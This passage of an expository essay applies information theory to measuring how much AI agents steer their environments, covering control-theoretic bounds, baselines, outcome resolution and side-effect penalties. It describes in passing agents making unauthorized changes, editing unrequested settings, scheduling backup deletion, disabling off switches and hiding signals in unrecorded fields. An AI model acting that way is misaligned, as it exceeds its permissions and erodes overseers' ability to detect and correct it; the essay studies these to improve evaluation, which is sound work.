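Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish two kinds of intervention. One scrambles the information the system has at the start. The other leaves that information intact and scrambles the transfer entropy from the environment to the system, which tests the information the system acquires later. For an AI agent, these interventions would separate what it knew before the run from what it read during it.

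*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies the second intervention to a simulated forager and plots its viability against the transfer entropy from its sensor. The curve has a plateau where the forager loses information without losing viability. Cutting information beyond the plateau reduces its viability.

This is a counterfactual baseline much like a blurred policy, but its outcome variable is always persistence, which suits living things better than AI agents. The server agent's log raises server uptime by 42 percentage points compared with the blurred policy, but the agent would persist equally well without the log, so by this definition the log contains no semantic information for it. An evaluator could keep the method but measure a different outcome, by adding noise to what the agent reads and plotting how its steering of the server declines.

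### What carries over to AI systems

The definitions of mutual information and transfer entropy don't involve heat or molecules, so they apply equally to an agent reading a log. But we can't infer how much information an agent used from the energy it consumed. The server agent needs 1.57 bits to identify which of the four conditions it faces, and at room temperature the physical minimum energy for handling those bits is about 4.5 zeptojoules. If the model runs for ten seconds on a chip that draws 500 watts, it uses 5,000 joules, about $10^{24}$ times as much.

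Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, nevertheless propose measuring AI systems in bits per joule. They use two measures: the number of new bits about the environment a system stores per joule, and empowerment per joule. They recommend stating the null policy and its energy use, since otherwise a robot that only waits while its surroundings change might seem to have control without using energy. Like policy information capacity, empowerment is the same for a skilled controller and a clumsy one, because it assumes the best possible distribution of actions.

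In Takahashi and Hayashi's worked example, a language model with 1 billion parameters needs 0.45 fewer bits per word-piece to encode a test text than one with 410 million. Over a billion word-pieces, the larger model saves about 450 million bits, and training it takes an extra 4.4 billion joules. That is 0.1 bits per joule, compared with a physical limit of about $3.5\times10^{20}$. The length of the test text is a choice, and doubling it would double the score. They stress that the numbers are useful only for comparing systems under the same conventions. They also prove that bits per joule has no upper limit if the energy needed to blank memory isn't counted, because a system can then copy information using arbitrarily little energy.

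Physical work and steering can rank policies differently. Boyd, Crutchfield and Gu (2020) show in *Thermodynamic Machine Learning through Maximum Work Production* that, among agents that harvest energy from signals they can't influence, the one whose model gives the observed data the highest probability extracts the most work. Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) found in *The Work Capacity of Channels with Memory* that this link between prediction and work can fail when the agent's actions affect its next observation. In their framework, the average work per round, in units of $kT\ln2$, is the entropy of the agent's action minus the entropy of its next observation, both given its memory. Forgetting an action raises the first term, but remembering it can lower the second by helping the agent predict the observation.

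In their example, action 0 always produces observation 0, and action 1 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The table adds a measure of how far each policy steers the observations, which is the KL divergence from a policy that picks each action half the time.

| Policy | Work per round ($kT\ln2$) | Steering (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes action 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Takes action 0 in 71% of rounds, then forgets | 0.272 | 0.046 |
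| Takes either action half the time, then forgets | 0.189 | 0 |

The first policy predicts its observations perfectly and steers them most, but extracts no work. The second extracts as much as any agent can.

Some writers on AI safety go further and describe AI systems as sources of "cognitive work", by analogy with power stations. Because energy is conserved, we can infer how much work an engine did from the heat that entered it and the change in its internal energy, without seeing how it did the work. The analogy has a difficulty, because no known law conserves steering or optimization power. One agent may need a week to find a flaw in a server's software, while another agent with a copy of its notes can exploit the flaw in a minute and change the server just as much.

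Information theory sets limits, which defenders of the analogy offer as the missing laws. For example, no amount of processing can increase the information that an observation contains about the environment. But these limits ignore how hard the information is to extract. In many encryption schemes, the public key completely determines the private key, so an agent that reads the public key has, by this measure, all the information in the private key, even though it can't decrypt messages if the scheme is secure.

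## How much steering can information about the environment explain?

The second law with feedback has a counterpart that involves no heat or energy. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) shows that each bit a policy learns about the state of its environment can lower the environment's entropy by at most one bit beyond what control without that information could achieve.

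Write $S$ for the environment's state before the action, $A$ for the action and $Y$ for the state afterwards. Entropy reduction in this section means the fall from the starting state to the final state, $H(S)-H(Y)$. The theorem is

$$H(S)-H(Y)\ \le\ B+I(S;A).$$

$I(S;A)$ is the mutual information between the starting state and the action, which is zero for a blind policy. $B$ is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve in this environment, from any starting distribution.

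Suppose the environment is a single bit, and the policy can either leave it alone or flip it. Neither action by itself makes the bit more predictable, so $B=0$. A policy that sees the bit can flip it whenever it is 1, so it always ends as 0. If the bit started as a fair coin toss, its entropy falls by 1 bit, which is the most that the policy's 1 bit of information allows. If the policy's sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the entropy reduction and the information both fall to 0.53 bits.

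### The proof

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) contains a proof that treats a policy that observes the environment as a collection of policies that don't.

1. Take only the runs in which the policy chose a particular action $a$. The starting states in these runs follow the distribution $P(s\mid a)$. It is usually narrower than $P(s)$, because the policy chose $a$ in response to what it saw.
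2. The final states in these runs follow $P(y\mid a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,P(y\mid s,a)$. A blind policy that always takes $a$ would produce the same distribution if the environment started from $P(s\mid a)$. The entropy reduction within this group of runs is therefore at most $B$.
3. Averaging over the actions gives $H(S\mid A)-H(Y\mid A)\le B$.
4. Someone who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so $H(Y)\ge H(Y\mid A)$. Therefore

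$$H(S)-H(Y)\ \le\ H(S)-H(Y\mid A)\ \le\ H(S)-H(S\mid A)+B\ =\ I(S;A)+B.$$

A policy can fall short of the limit by using its information badly. Suppose a controller tries to move an object to a target, and its sensor's error is as large on average as the object's initial distance from the target. If both follow a bell curve, a reading contains half a bit of information about the object's position. If the controller moves the object by the full measured distance, the sensor's error replaces the initial error, so the entropy of the object's position doesn't fall. Moving it by half that distance halves the variance and lowers the entropy by half a bit, the most the theorem allows.

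$B$ can also be negative, if every available action makes the environment less predictable. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* includes simulations of a chaotic system in which small differences grow by an average factor of about 1.5 at each step. This adds 0.59 bits of entropy per step, so a controller needs at least 0.59 bits of information per step to hold the system in place. Keeping the system within a given interval requires a sensor resolution no coarser than about two-thirds of that interval. Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories for each of four targets, and the controller came close to this limit but did not beat it.

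For runs with many steps, they propose counting only the information that is new at each step, much as transfer entropy does.

### A five-bit guessing game

*Proof Explained*, an online walkthrough of the theorem, applies it to a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player types a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

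A blind player who always types 11111 turns two starting strings, 00000 and 11111, into the same output and leaves the other 30 unchanged. If those two strings have a combined probability of $q$, this lowers the entropy by at most $q$ bits. When all 32 strings are equally likely, the entropy falls by only 0.06 bits. When the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability, it falls by a full bit. No blind player can lower the entropy by more than that, whatever the starting distribution, so $B=1$.

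Now suppose the player sees the first four bits and always guesses that the fifth is 1. The guess is right half the time. The output is then 00000 with probability 17/32, counting the one case where the computer picked 00000 itself, and each of the other 15 strings ending in 0 has a probability of 1/32. The output's entropy is

$$\tfrac{17}{32}\log_2\tfrac{32}{17}+\tfrac{15}{32}\times5\approx2.83\text{ bits}.$$

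The entropy has fallen by 2.17 bits. Subtracting $B$ leaves 1.17 bits, so anyone who sees only this fall can conclude that the player uses at least 1.17 bits of information, although the player actually uses 4 bits.

Testing the same player from a different starting distribution can give a better estimate. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player is always right and the entropy falls from 4 bits to zero, which certifies 3 bits. An evaluator who sees what the player types can also improve the estimate by using $H(Y\mid A)$ from the proof in place of $H(Y)$, which certifies 3.06 bits when all 32 strings are equally likely. But someone who knows both the secret strings and the player's guesses can calculate the mutual information directly, without the theorem.

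In a harsher version of the game, if the strings don't match, the computer randomly outputs one of the 31 strings other than 00000. A blind player can no longer lower the entropy from any start, so $B=0$.

| Game | Strings the computer picks from | Entropy reduction (bits) | $B$ (bits) | Certified (bits) | Used (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All 32 | 2.17 | 1 | 1.17 | 4 |
| Original | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
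| Harsher | All 32 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 | 4 |
| Harsher | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The harsher game also shows why $B$ has to cover every starting distribution. Suppose the computer tosses a coin to pick between 11110 and 11111. A player who sees the string always matches it, lowering the entropy by 1 bit with 1 bit of information. A blind player matches it half the time at best, and the random outputs after wrong guesses raise the entropy by 2.48 bits. If $B$ covered only this starting distribution, it would be −2.48, and the theorem would wrongly imply that the entropy must rise by at least 1.48 bits for a player with 1 bit of information.

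So the rule that one bit of information reduces entropy by at most one extra bit holds only in comparison with a blind policy that has the most favourable start. Compared with a blind policy in the *same* situation, the bit in this example reduces entropy by an extra 3.48 bits.

### A 50-bit password that controls a million bits

Wentworth asked whether observing one bit can give an agent at most one more bit of optimization. In this setup, the agent receives a randomly chosen goal and acts to bring it about. Its score is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, which is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal by seeing the outcome.

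Suppose the outcome is 1 if the agent's action differs from a coin toss, and 0 if they match. An agent that can't see the coin can't change the outcome's probabilities, so it scores zero. An agent that sees the coin can choose either outcome, so it scores 1 bit, which fits the conjecture.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on attempts by a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. In it, a machine displays any million-bit message that arrives with the right 50-bit password, and displays zeros if the password is wrong. Without the password, the agent has one chance in $2^{50}$ of guessing it, so it controls about a billionth of a bit on average. Learning the password raises this to a million bits.

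This is consistent with the theorem, because Wentworth's score measures an agent's ability to produce many different outcomes, whereas the theorem's entropy reduction measures how much more predictable the agent makes the outcome. For example, an agent that fills a blank screen with a randomly assigned message scores a million bits on Wentworth's measure, but it *raises* the screen's entropy by the same amount.

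Suppose instead that the agent always replaces a million random bits with the same message. It lowers the entropy by a million bits while using 50 bits of information. The theorem allows this because $B$ is also a million bits. A blind policy does just as well if only one password is possible from the start. Even when all passwords are equally likely, a blind policy comes very close, because a wrong password also replaces the random bits with a predictable screen of zeros.

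KL divergence accounts for the 50 bits more directly. Let $\bar\pi$ be the blurred policy that takes the agent's actions with the same frequencies but without any information about the state. Then

$$D(P_\pi\,\|\,P_{\bar\pi})\ \le\ I(S;A).$$

The starting states and the overall frequencies of the actions are the same under both policies. The policies differ only in how the action depends on the state, and the KL divergence between their joint distributions of state and action is exactly $I(S;A)$. The environment can't increase this divergence when it turns the state and action into an outcome.

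The blurred version of the password agent sends the same message with a random password, so it succeeds once in $2^{50}$ tries. The agent's divergence from this blurred version is 50 bits, equal to the information the agent uses. Its divergence from a policy that types both the password and the message at random is 1,000,050 bits. Knowing the password accounts for 50 of these bits, and choosing the message accounts for the other 1,000,000.

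Limiting how much an agent can read doesn't limit how much it can steer. For example, an agent that finds a short access key in a configuration file may gain control of an entire database.

Some commenters thought the example was a cheat, since few things in the world work like locks. An agent also has to know how the lock works. A later post examined this requirement in a toy world made of a tape of bits, where a lock swaps two blocks of the tape if the key is right. If the tape has four million bits and each block has a million, listing the swaps one by one takes 88 bits each, or 88 million bits in total, far more than the million bits the agent controls. But the rule is repetitive, and stating it as a loop takes only about 108 bits. People likewise exploit physical laws that take much less space to write down than the changes they make possible.

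### Why the same proof fails for expected utility

Evaluators who know a system's goal may prefer to ask how much information a gain in expected utility requires. *Proof Explained* lists this as an open problem. Reusing the proof for expected utility gives a true but useless bound.

Let $U$ be the largest gain in expected utility that a blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Within the runs where the policy takes a given action, the gain is at most $U$, for the same reason as before. Expected utility is linear, so the total gain is the average of these gains over the actions, and it is also at most $U$. Mutual information appeared in the entropy case because entropy isn't linear. It was the difference between $H(S)$ and the average entropy within groups of runs that share an action, $H(S\mid A)$.

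The resulting bound only limits a sighted policy's gain to that of the luckiest blind one. In the earlier server example, the luckiest blind policy always applies fix A to a server that always has fault A, which raises the chance of a running server from 0% to 100%. The agent, which reads the log, raises it from 20% to 100%. The bound therefore doesn't show that the agent used any information, although no blind policy could match the agent on the actual mix of faults.

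Comparing the agent with its blurred version on that same mix works better. The agent's KL divergence from the blurred policy was 0.79 bits, so by the inequality above, the agent must use at least that much information. Delvenne and Sandberg extended the theorem's analysis to more general convex costs, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

### Goals that are distributions

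In August 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail Research, a group that studies the theory of agents, published a version of the theorem for policies that aim at a goal. The fellow said that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol helped significantly with the proofs.

The goal is a distribution $G(y\mid s)$ over the outcomes that should follow from each state $s$. A policy's loss is its average KL divergence from that goal:

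$$L(\pi)=\sum_s P(s)\,D\big(G(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,P_\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The loss is zero if the policy produces exactly the distribution that the goal prescribes. If the goal is a single outcome, such as a running server, the loss is the average, over the starting states, of minus the base-two logarithm of the chance of reaching it. Giving up on even a rare fault makes the loss infinite, because the chance of success on that fault is zero.

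The goal can also be a distribution of outcomes. A poker player with a fairly strong hand should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold, because opponents can exploit a player who always does the same thing. Unlike entropy reduction, this loss doesn't penalize that variety.

The theorem compares a policy with its blurred version $\bar\pi$, which keeps only some chosen information $z$:

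$$L(\bar\pi)-L(\pi)\ \le\ I(S;A\mid Z)+\text{correction}.$$

$I(S;A\mid Z)$ is the information about the state that the policy uses beyond what $z$ contains. The correction is zero when the policy meets the goal exactly. In that case, the theorem follows from applying the inequality between KL divergence and mutual information to each starting state separately.

The theorem needs a correction to hold when the policy sometimes fails to reach the goal. Suppose an agent types the right 50-bit password half the time and a random one otherwise. Its loss is 1 bit, because it succeeds half the time, while the loss of its blurred version is 50 bits. The agent's information therefore reduces the loss by 49 bits, but the mutual information between the password and what the agent types is only 24 bits.

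The blurred policy depends on how often the agent takes each action, which an evaluator may not know. The evaluator can instead use the lowest loss of any policy restricted to $z$, because the blurred policy can't do better than that. Calculating this minimum requires only the goal, the environment's rules and the probabilities of its starting states, whereas calculating $B$ in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem requires a search over every possible starting distribution.

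In one of the fellow's examples, a person has to go out suitably dressed, which means taking an umbrella only when it rains. Staying at home always fails. If it rains half the time, the best policy under this loss without knowing the weather is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which has a loss of 1 bit. Somebody who is always suitably dressed must therefore use at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The new theorem shows that somebody who gets it right 99% of the time must also use some information about the weather.

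Touchette and Lloyd's theorem gives no useful bound in the 99% case. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the result has 0.08 bits, a reduction of 0.92 bits. But a blind policy of always staying at home makes failure certain, which reduces the entropy by a full bit. Since $B$ takes into account blind policies that reliably bring about the wrong result, it can easily exceed the entropy reduction that a successful agent achieves.

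In a second example, an agent has five possible actions for repairing a service with six possible faults. It always picks an action that works, and the new theorem again certifies more information than the old one. The server agent shows the same pattern with figures that are easy to check. Its server is healthy on 20% of nights, has fault A on 60%, and has faults B and C on 10% each.

The best blind policy under the new loss applies fix A 75% of the time and the other two fixes 12.5% of the time each. Its loss is

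$$0.6\log_2\tfrac1{0.75}+0.2\log_2\tfrac1{0.125}\approx0.85\text{ bits}.$$

Always applying fix A would keep the server running more often, but its loss would be infinite.

The fellow describes an iterative method for finding this minimum. It starts with equal weights on all actions. In each round, it gives more weight to actions that succeed where the current mix tends to fail. For the server, the loss starts at 1.60 bits and falls to 0.92 after one round and 0.86 after two.

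| Method | What the evaluator records or knows | Information certified (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Touchette and Lloyd | Whether the server is running | 0 |
| Touchette and Lloyd | Which fault, if any, remains | 0.57 |
| New theorem, best blind policy | Success on every kind of fault | 0.85 |
| New theorem, blurred policy | The above, and how often the agent makes each move | 1.11 |
| Direct calculation | The agent's move in each condition | 1.57 |

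The older theorem certifies nothing if the evaluator records only whether the server is running, because waiting then turns three equally likely faults into the single outcome "down". This reduces entropy by 1.58 bits, slightly more than the agent's 1.57. The agent's perfect record alone can certify at most the 0.85 bits in the third row. An agent with exactly that much information could match the record by choosing among the fixes at random on healthy nights, in the proportions that the best blind policy uses.

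### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

$I(S;A)$ measures what a policy's actions reveal about the current state. It doesn't include knowledge of how the environment works, such as which fix repairs which fault. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, first released February 2026) measures that knowledge for a policy known to be optimal. The paper considers a hypothetical observer who initially knows nothing about the environment's rules and then learns which policy is best for that environment.

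The environment has $n$ states, and the agent can take $m$ actions in each. Its rules are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after each action, and the observer initially treats all possible rules as equally likely. The agent sees the current state, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state. It maximizes a reward that depends on the state and isn't the same everywhere. Harwood and colleagues prove that the optimal policy then reveals exactly

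$$n\log_2m\text{ bits}$$

about the environment. With four states and four actions, this is 8 bits.

There are $m^n$ such policies. Each is optimal for an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one is best into one where the other is best. Exact ties have probability zero under the observer's prior, because they require a coincidence among the probabilities. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the environment down to one of $m^n$ equally likely groups, which provides $\log_2 m^n=n\log_2m$ bits of information. The result is the same whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed period, its long-run average reward or a discounted sum of rewards.

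This is also the number of bits needed to write down the policy, and it doesn't depend on how much the agent's choices matter. If the best action in every state raises the chance of a reward by only one in a billion, the optimal policy still reveals $n\log_2m$ bits, even though it steers the environment barely more than a random policy does. Ties between actions are also common in environments that people design. On a night when the server is healthy, all four of the agent's moves leave it running, so the move it chooses reveals nothing about which moves work.

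Harwood and colleagues build on *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which requires an agent that can pursue many goals instead of one. The agent is offered a choice between two bets about an action. One bet wins if the action leads to a particular state at least $k$ times in 100 attempts, and the other wins if it does so fewer than $k$ times. If the agent takes the first bet up to $k=70$ and the second from $k=71$, its choices imply that the action leads to that state with a probability of about 70%. Repeating this for every state and action recovers an approximate model of the whole environment, which becomes more accurate as the agent succeeds at more complex goals.

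Harwood and colleagues' result assumes a perfectly optimal policy, and they do not establish how much a nearly optimal one reveals. This limitation matters for language-model agents, which act partly at random, remember earlier steps and rarely see the full state of their environment.

### Using the theorems in an evaluation

An evaluator has to measure an agent's steering before using any of the theorems that compare the agent with a blind or blurred policy. The evaluator then uses the server agent's success rate, or the entropy of the state it leaves behind, to calculate a minimum amount of information that the agent must have used. An agent isn't necessarily blind if this minimum is zero, as the umbrella example illustrates. A large minimum doesn't show whether the agent read the information during the run or learned it in training.

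## Which outcomes should be recorded?

Even with a fixed baseline, the choice of which outcomes to record can change both the measured rate of steering and how models rank. In the email, calendar and ticket tests of *Task Success Is Not Enough*, models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs. Counting only changes that people outside the workspace could see halves the rate to 7.6% and reorders some of the models. GLM-5 made unauthorized changes in fewer runs than Claude Opus 4.6 (11.9% against 13.4%), but made changes visible to outsiders in more runs (8.0% against 5.0%). These gaps are small, at three and six runs out of 201.

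### Merging outcomes can only lower the KL divergence

Let $X$ be the full record of a run, and let $Y$ be a coarser variable that treats some values of $X$ as the same. The data-processing inequality states that

$$D(P_\pi^Y\,\|\,P_0^Y)\ \le\ D(P_\pi^X\,\|\,P_0^X),$$

where the superscripts show which variable the evaluator compares. The proof is short:

1. $X$ determines $Y$, so the pair $(X,Y)$ has the same divergence as $X$ alone.
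2. Each probability factors as $P(x,y)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, so the logarithm of the ratio splits into two terms. Averaging them gives
$$D(P_\pi^X\|P_0^X)=D(P_\pi^Y\|P_0^Y)+\sum_yP_\pi(y)\,D\big(P_\pi(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,P_0(\cdot\mid y)\big).$$
3. The last sum is an average of KL divergences, and none of them can be negative. Dropping it leaves the inequality.

The inequality also holds if $Y$ is a noisy reading of $X$, as long as the noise works the same way under both policies. van Erven and Harremoës (2012) show in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that sorting outcomes into finitely many groups never raises the measured divergence above the full value, and can bring it as close to that value as one likes. A coarse outcome variable therefore gives a lower bound on steering. For example, the meeting assistant's divergence from its baseline was 2.44 bits when the evaluator recorded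 the exact slot, but only 0.76 bits when recording just whether the meeting was in the afternoon.

A measured value of zero does not mean that there was no steering. Suppose a baseline leaves each of two doors open half the time, independently, while an agent leaves both open half the time and both shut the other half. Each door is open half the time under either policy, so an evaluator who scores the doors separately measures zero for each. Recording their joint state gives 1 bit.

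Whether entropy falls or rises can depend on which outcomes the evaluator records. Suppose the baseline leaves a report blank half the time and otherwise writes one of 16 equally good versions, each equally often. The agent always writes one of the 16, also equally often. If the evaluator records only whether there is a report, the entropy falls from 1 bit to zero. If the evaluator records the exact text, the entropy rises from 3 bits to 4. The agent's KL divergence from the baseline is 1 bit in both cases.

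### One case at three resolutions

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug, and the baseline is an earlier model. The agent's fix passes the tests in 90% of runs, compared with 50% for the earlier model. The agent also edits the deployment settings, which nobody asked for, in 40% of runs, compared with 1% for the earlier model. It takes 90 seconds on average, while the earlier model takes 60, and both times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. For simplicity, assume that these three outcomes vary independently.

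| What the evaluator records | KL divergence (bits) | What the finer record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tests pass | 0.53 | – |
| Test result and list of changed files | 2.23 | 1.70 bits from the settings file |
| Full disk image | At least 28.2 | 26 bits from timestamps |

The 26 bits come from the formula for two bell curves of equal width, whose KL divergence is half the square of the gap between their means in standard deviations. Here that is $6^2/2=18$ natural-log units. Anyone who read the timestamps could tell which model had run, but hardly anyone would care about that difference. Including it also makes the score less sensitive to the differences that matter. If a retrained agent stopped editing the settings, the score for the list of files would fall from 2.23 bits to 0.55, while the score for the disk image would fall by only 6%.

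Random details that vary in the same way under both policies, such as the names of temporary files, add nothing to the true divergence. But they make every disk image different, so an evaluator who estimated the divergence by counting how often each image appeared would conclude that two sets of runs from the same policy differ completely.

The usual remedy is to decide which differences to ignore. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on copies of Slack, Google Calendar and two other workplace services. It saves the databases before and after each run and lists every insertion, deletion and update. Each change must either match something the task requires or involve only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. The agent fails the task if it makes any other change. *ComplexMCP* (2026) instead counts the elements that changed but should have stayed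 the same, so a misplaced comma in a settings file counts as much as a wrong password.

Ignoring a field merges outcomes that differ only in that field, so the remaining score is still a valid lower bound. But it also hides anything a system does through that field, such as passing on a message in the timestamps. *Agent-Diff* leaves effects such as notifications out of its copied services because the agent can't see them. That makes sense for grading a task, but a notification that interrupts forty people is an effect worth measuring.

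Some measures require the evaluator to state the resolution. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) scores a system by the relative increase in the probability of outcomes that are rare under a passive baseline but still valid. This score depends heavily on how finely the evaluator divides the outcomes. A system that always reaches a group of outcomes with a baseline probability of one in 1,000 scores 999. If the evaluator splits that group into ten equally likely parts and the system always reaches the same part, it scores 9,999.

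### When should the evaluator look?

Measured steering also depends on when the evaluator records the outcome. Suppose an agent always leaves a door open, and the baseline leaves it open half the time. Each hour there is a 20% chance that somebody passes and leaves the door open or shut at random. The KL divergence from the baseline is 1 bit at first, 0.53 bits after one hour, 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten.

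If the evaluator records the full state of the environment, steering cannot increase after the system stops acting. Cover's *Which Processes Satisfy the Second Law?* proves this for environments in which the next state depends only on the current one. Once the system stops acting, the same rules turn each state into the next under both policies, so by the data processing inequality, the divergence between their state distributions cannot grow. Liang's *Remarkable evolutionary laws of absolute and relative entropies with dynamical systems* (2010) shows that this divergence stays constant in an environment without randomness, even a chaotic one, and that random disturbances never raise it.

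Measured steering can grow over time if the recorded variable is coarse. Suppose that an agent leaves behind a scheduled job that will delete the backups in seven days, and that it does this in half its runs while the baseline does it in 1%. An evaluator who records only whether the backups exist measures zero for six days and 2.33 bits on the seventh. Recording the list of scheduled jobs would have shown the 2.33 bits from the start. Cover warns that merging states can break the assumption behind the proof. It breaks here because whether the backups exist now doesn't determine whether they will exist later.

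In a chaotic environment, a coarse record may never reveal steering. A small nudge to the weather may change which days have storms next year without changing how often storms occur. An evaluator who compares storm frequency under the AI system's policy and the baseline policy will find no difference, even though almost every run turned out differently.

Steering therefore varies over time, and a single number measures it at only one time. A practical approach is to stop the agent, let the environment continue in the same way after both policies, and record the outcome at times chosen beforehand, such as an hour, a day and a month later. Another is to compare whole histories up to each time. The KL divergence between histories never falls as they get longer, because a longer history contains the shorter one. In the door example, an evaluator with a complete history would still measure 1 bit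 after ten hours, because the history includes how the agent left the door.

### Recording options instead of states

An agent that deletes a file changes the disk in the same way whether or not a backup exists, but with a backup, somebody can restore the file in a minute. Researchers who study side effects have proposed outcome variables that capture this difference by recording what remains possible.

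Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. Reachability is zero if no policy can ever get there. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability in the current state $s$ compared with the baseline state $s'$:

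$$d_{RR}(s;s')=\frac1{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

Suppose a disk holds three files without backups, so it has eight possible states. With $\gamma=1$, all eight are reachable before any file is deleted. Deleting one file leaves four reachable states and gives a score of 0.5. Deleting two gives 0.75, and deleting all three gives 0.875. If every file has a backup, the score is zero no matter how many are deleted.

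A simpler measure depends only on whether the baseline state itself is still reachable, so it gives the maximum score of 1 as soon as one file is gone. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability in a grid world where a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box to the right, where it can still be moved, or take a shorter route by pushing it down into a corner, where it gets stuck. The agent can't exactly restore the starting state after either push, so the simpler measure penalized both equally. Agents trained with it took the shorter route, while agents trained with relative reachability pushed the box to the right.

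Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace the list of states with a set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions. Write $V_r(s)$ for the most reward $r$ that the agent could collect starting from $s$. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation, the change in *attainable utility* is

$$d_{AU}(s;s')=\frac1{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal R}\big|V_r(s')-V_r(s)\big|.$$

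This measure counts gains as well as losses. Disabling its own off switch can let an agent collect more of almost any reward than it could if people shut it down, so a measure of losses alone would not count it. Krakovna and colleagues found that some agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch when the baseline was inaction, while those penalized for any change did not.

The rewards needn't resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and in their grid worlds five were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that the abilities to reach different goals tend to go together, since a broken machine or a trapped box interferes with many plans.

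Empowerment also concerns options, but it measures how much control the agent has, regardless of which states it can reach. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. The agent's empowerment could stay the same, whereas relative reachability would count the loss of the sushi.

### Is the state of the world the wrong thing to measure?

Alexander Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2019), argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that impact happens to agents rather than to the world. On this view, an event has a large impact if it changes how well people can get what they want, and physical changes matter only through that effect. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would change the world's state enormously but make no difference to anyone. A $20,000 bonus feels just as important to someone who has no idea what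 money or anything else is made of.

This is persuasive about what makes a change important, and the 26 bits of timestamps illustrate it well. It is less helpful about what an evaluator should record, because predicting what people could still achieve requires a model of how the world works, and the evaluator has to give that model some description of the world's state.

The measures themselves have several known weaknesses:

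- They usually measure the *agent's* options, which can differ from other people's. An agent that keeps a private copy of a deleted file has lost nothing, but the file's owner has.
- Relative reachability weights all states equally, so losing a holiday photo counts as much as losing the customer database. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.
- Delayed effects can escape a one-step comparison here too. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch. Disabling it at the first step costs almost nothing in penalties, because an agent that waits can still do so at the second. With a discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1 instead of 250.
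- Penalizing gains discourages useful improvements along with grabs for power.
- The exact calculation of reachability is impractical in anything much larger than a grid world, because it covers every pair of states.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the practical difficulties by letting any scoring function replace the values $V_r$. It also adjusts the penalty's weight during use, with a formal guarantee on how often the system breaks the limit.

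An evaluator can also measure options directly. After each run, a fixed second agent or a human engineer takes over and attempts the same set of follow-up tasks, such as restoring a file or adding a user. If the engineer completes 18 of 20 tasks after the baseline runs but only 11 after the system runs, the system has left fewer options than the baseline did. These results depend only on the state each policy left, so the KL divergence between the two distributions of results is again a lower bound on how much the system steered that state.

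### Effects outside the record

Each of these variables covers only part of the world, and an agent's effects may extend beyond it. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for undoing agents' mistakes, notes that agents change remote services as well as the machine they run on, so restoring the local disk doesn't undo all their changes. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that models being tested had reached real outside systems through a misconfiguration. A steering score that covered only the simulated target would have missed those effects.

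The data-processing inequality gives an upper bound. If the system can affect the outside world only through a network connection, the KL divergence of everything outside can't exceed that of the complete traffic in both directions. This bound is infinite if the baseline never sends anything and the system sometimes does. Total variation distance obeys the same inequality and stays finite. If the system sends something in 3% of runs and the baseline never does, no event outside can differ in probability by more than three percentage points. Both bounds require a log of every connection, including any the evaluator believes to be closed.

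### Choosing variables before the test

Recording several variables shows benefits and drawbacks that an evaluator would miss by recording only one. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes a trial on 115 tasks in which a confirmation policy cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% for three models but reduced their success rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

The scores for different variables shouldn't just be added up. The sum would miss the 1 bit that the two doors score jointly, because each door scores zero separately, and it would count a fact twice if that fact were recorded under two names. Reporting each score separately, along with a joint score for the variables that seem likely to interact, avoids both errors.

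Testing many variables also produces false alarms. If a system steers none of 40 independent variables and the evaluator tests each at the 5% level, there is an 87% chance that at least one will appear to differ from the baseline. Dividing the threshold by 40, to 0.125%, brings that chance below 5% but makes small effects harder to detect. Evaluators should therefore choose a short list of variables, times and groupings before seeing any results. They can still explore the rest of the record if they confirm anything they find on new runs.

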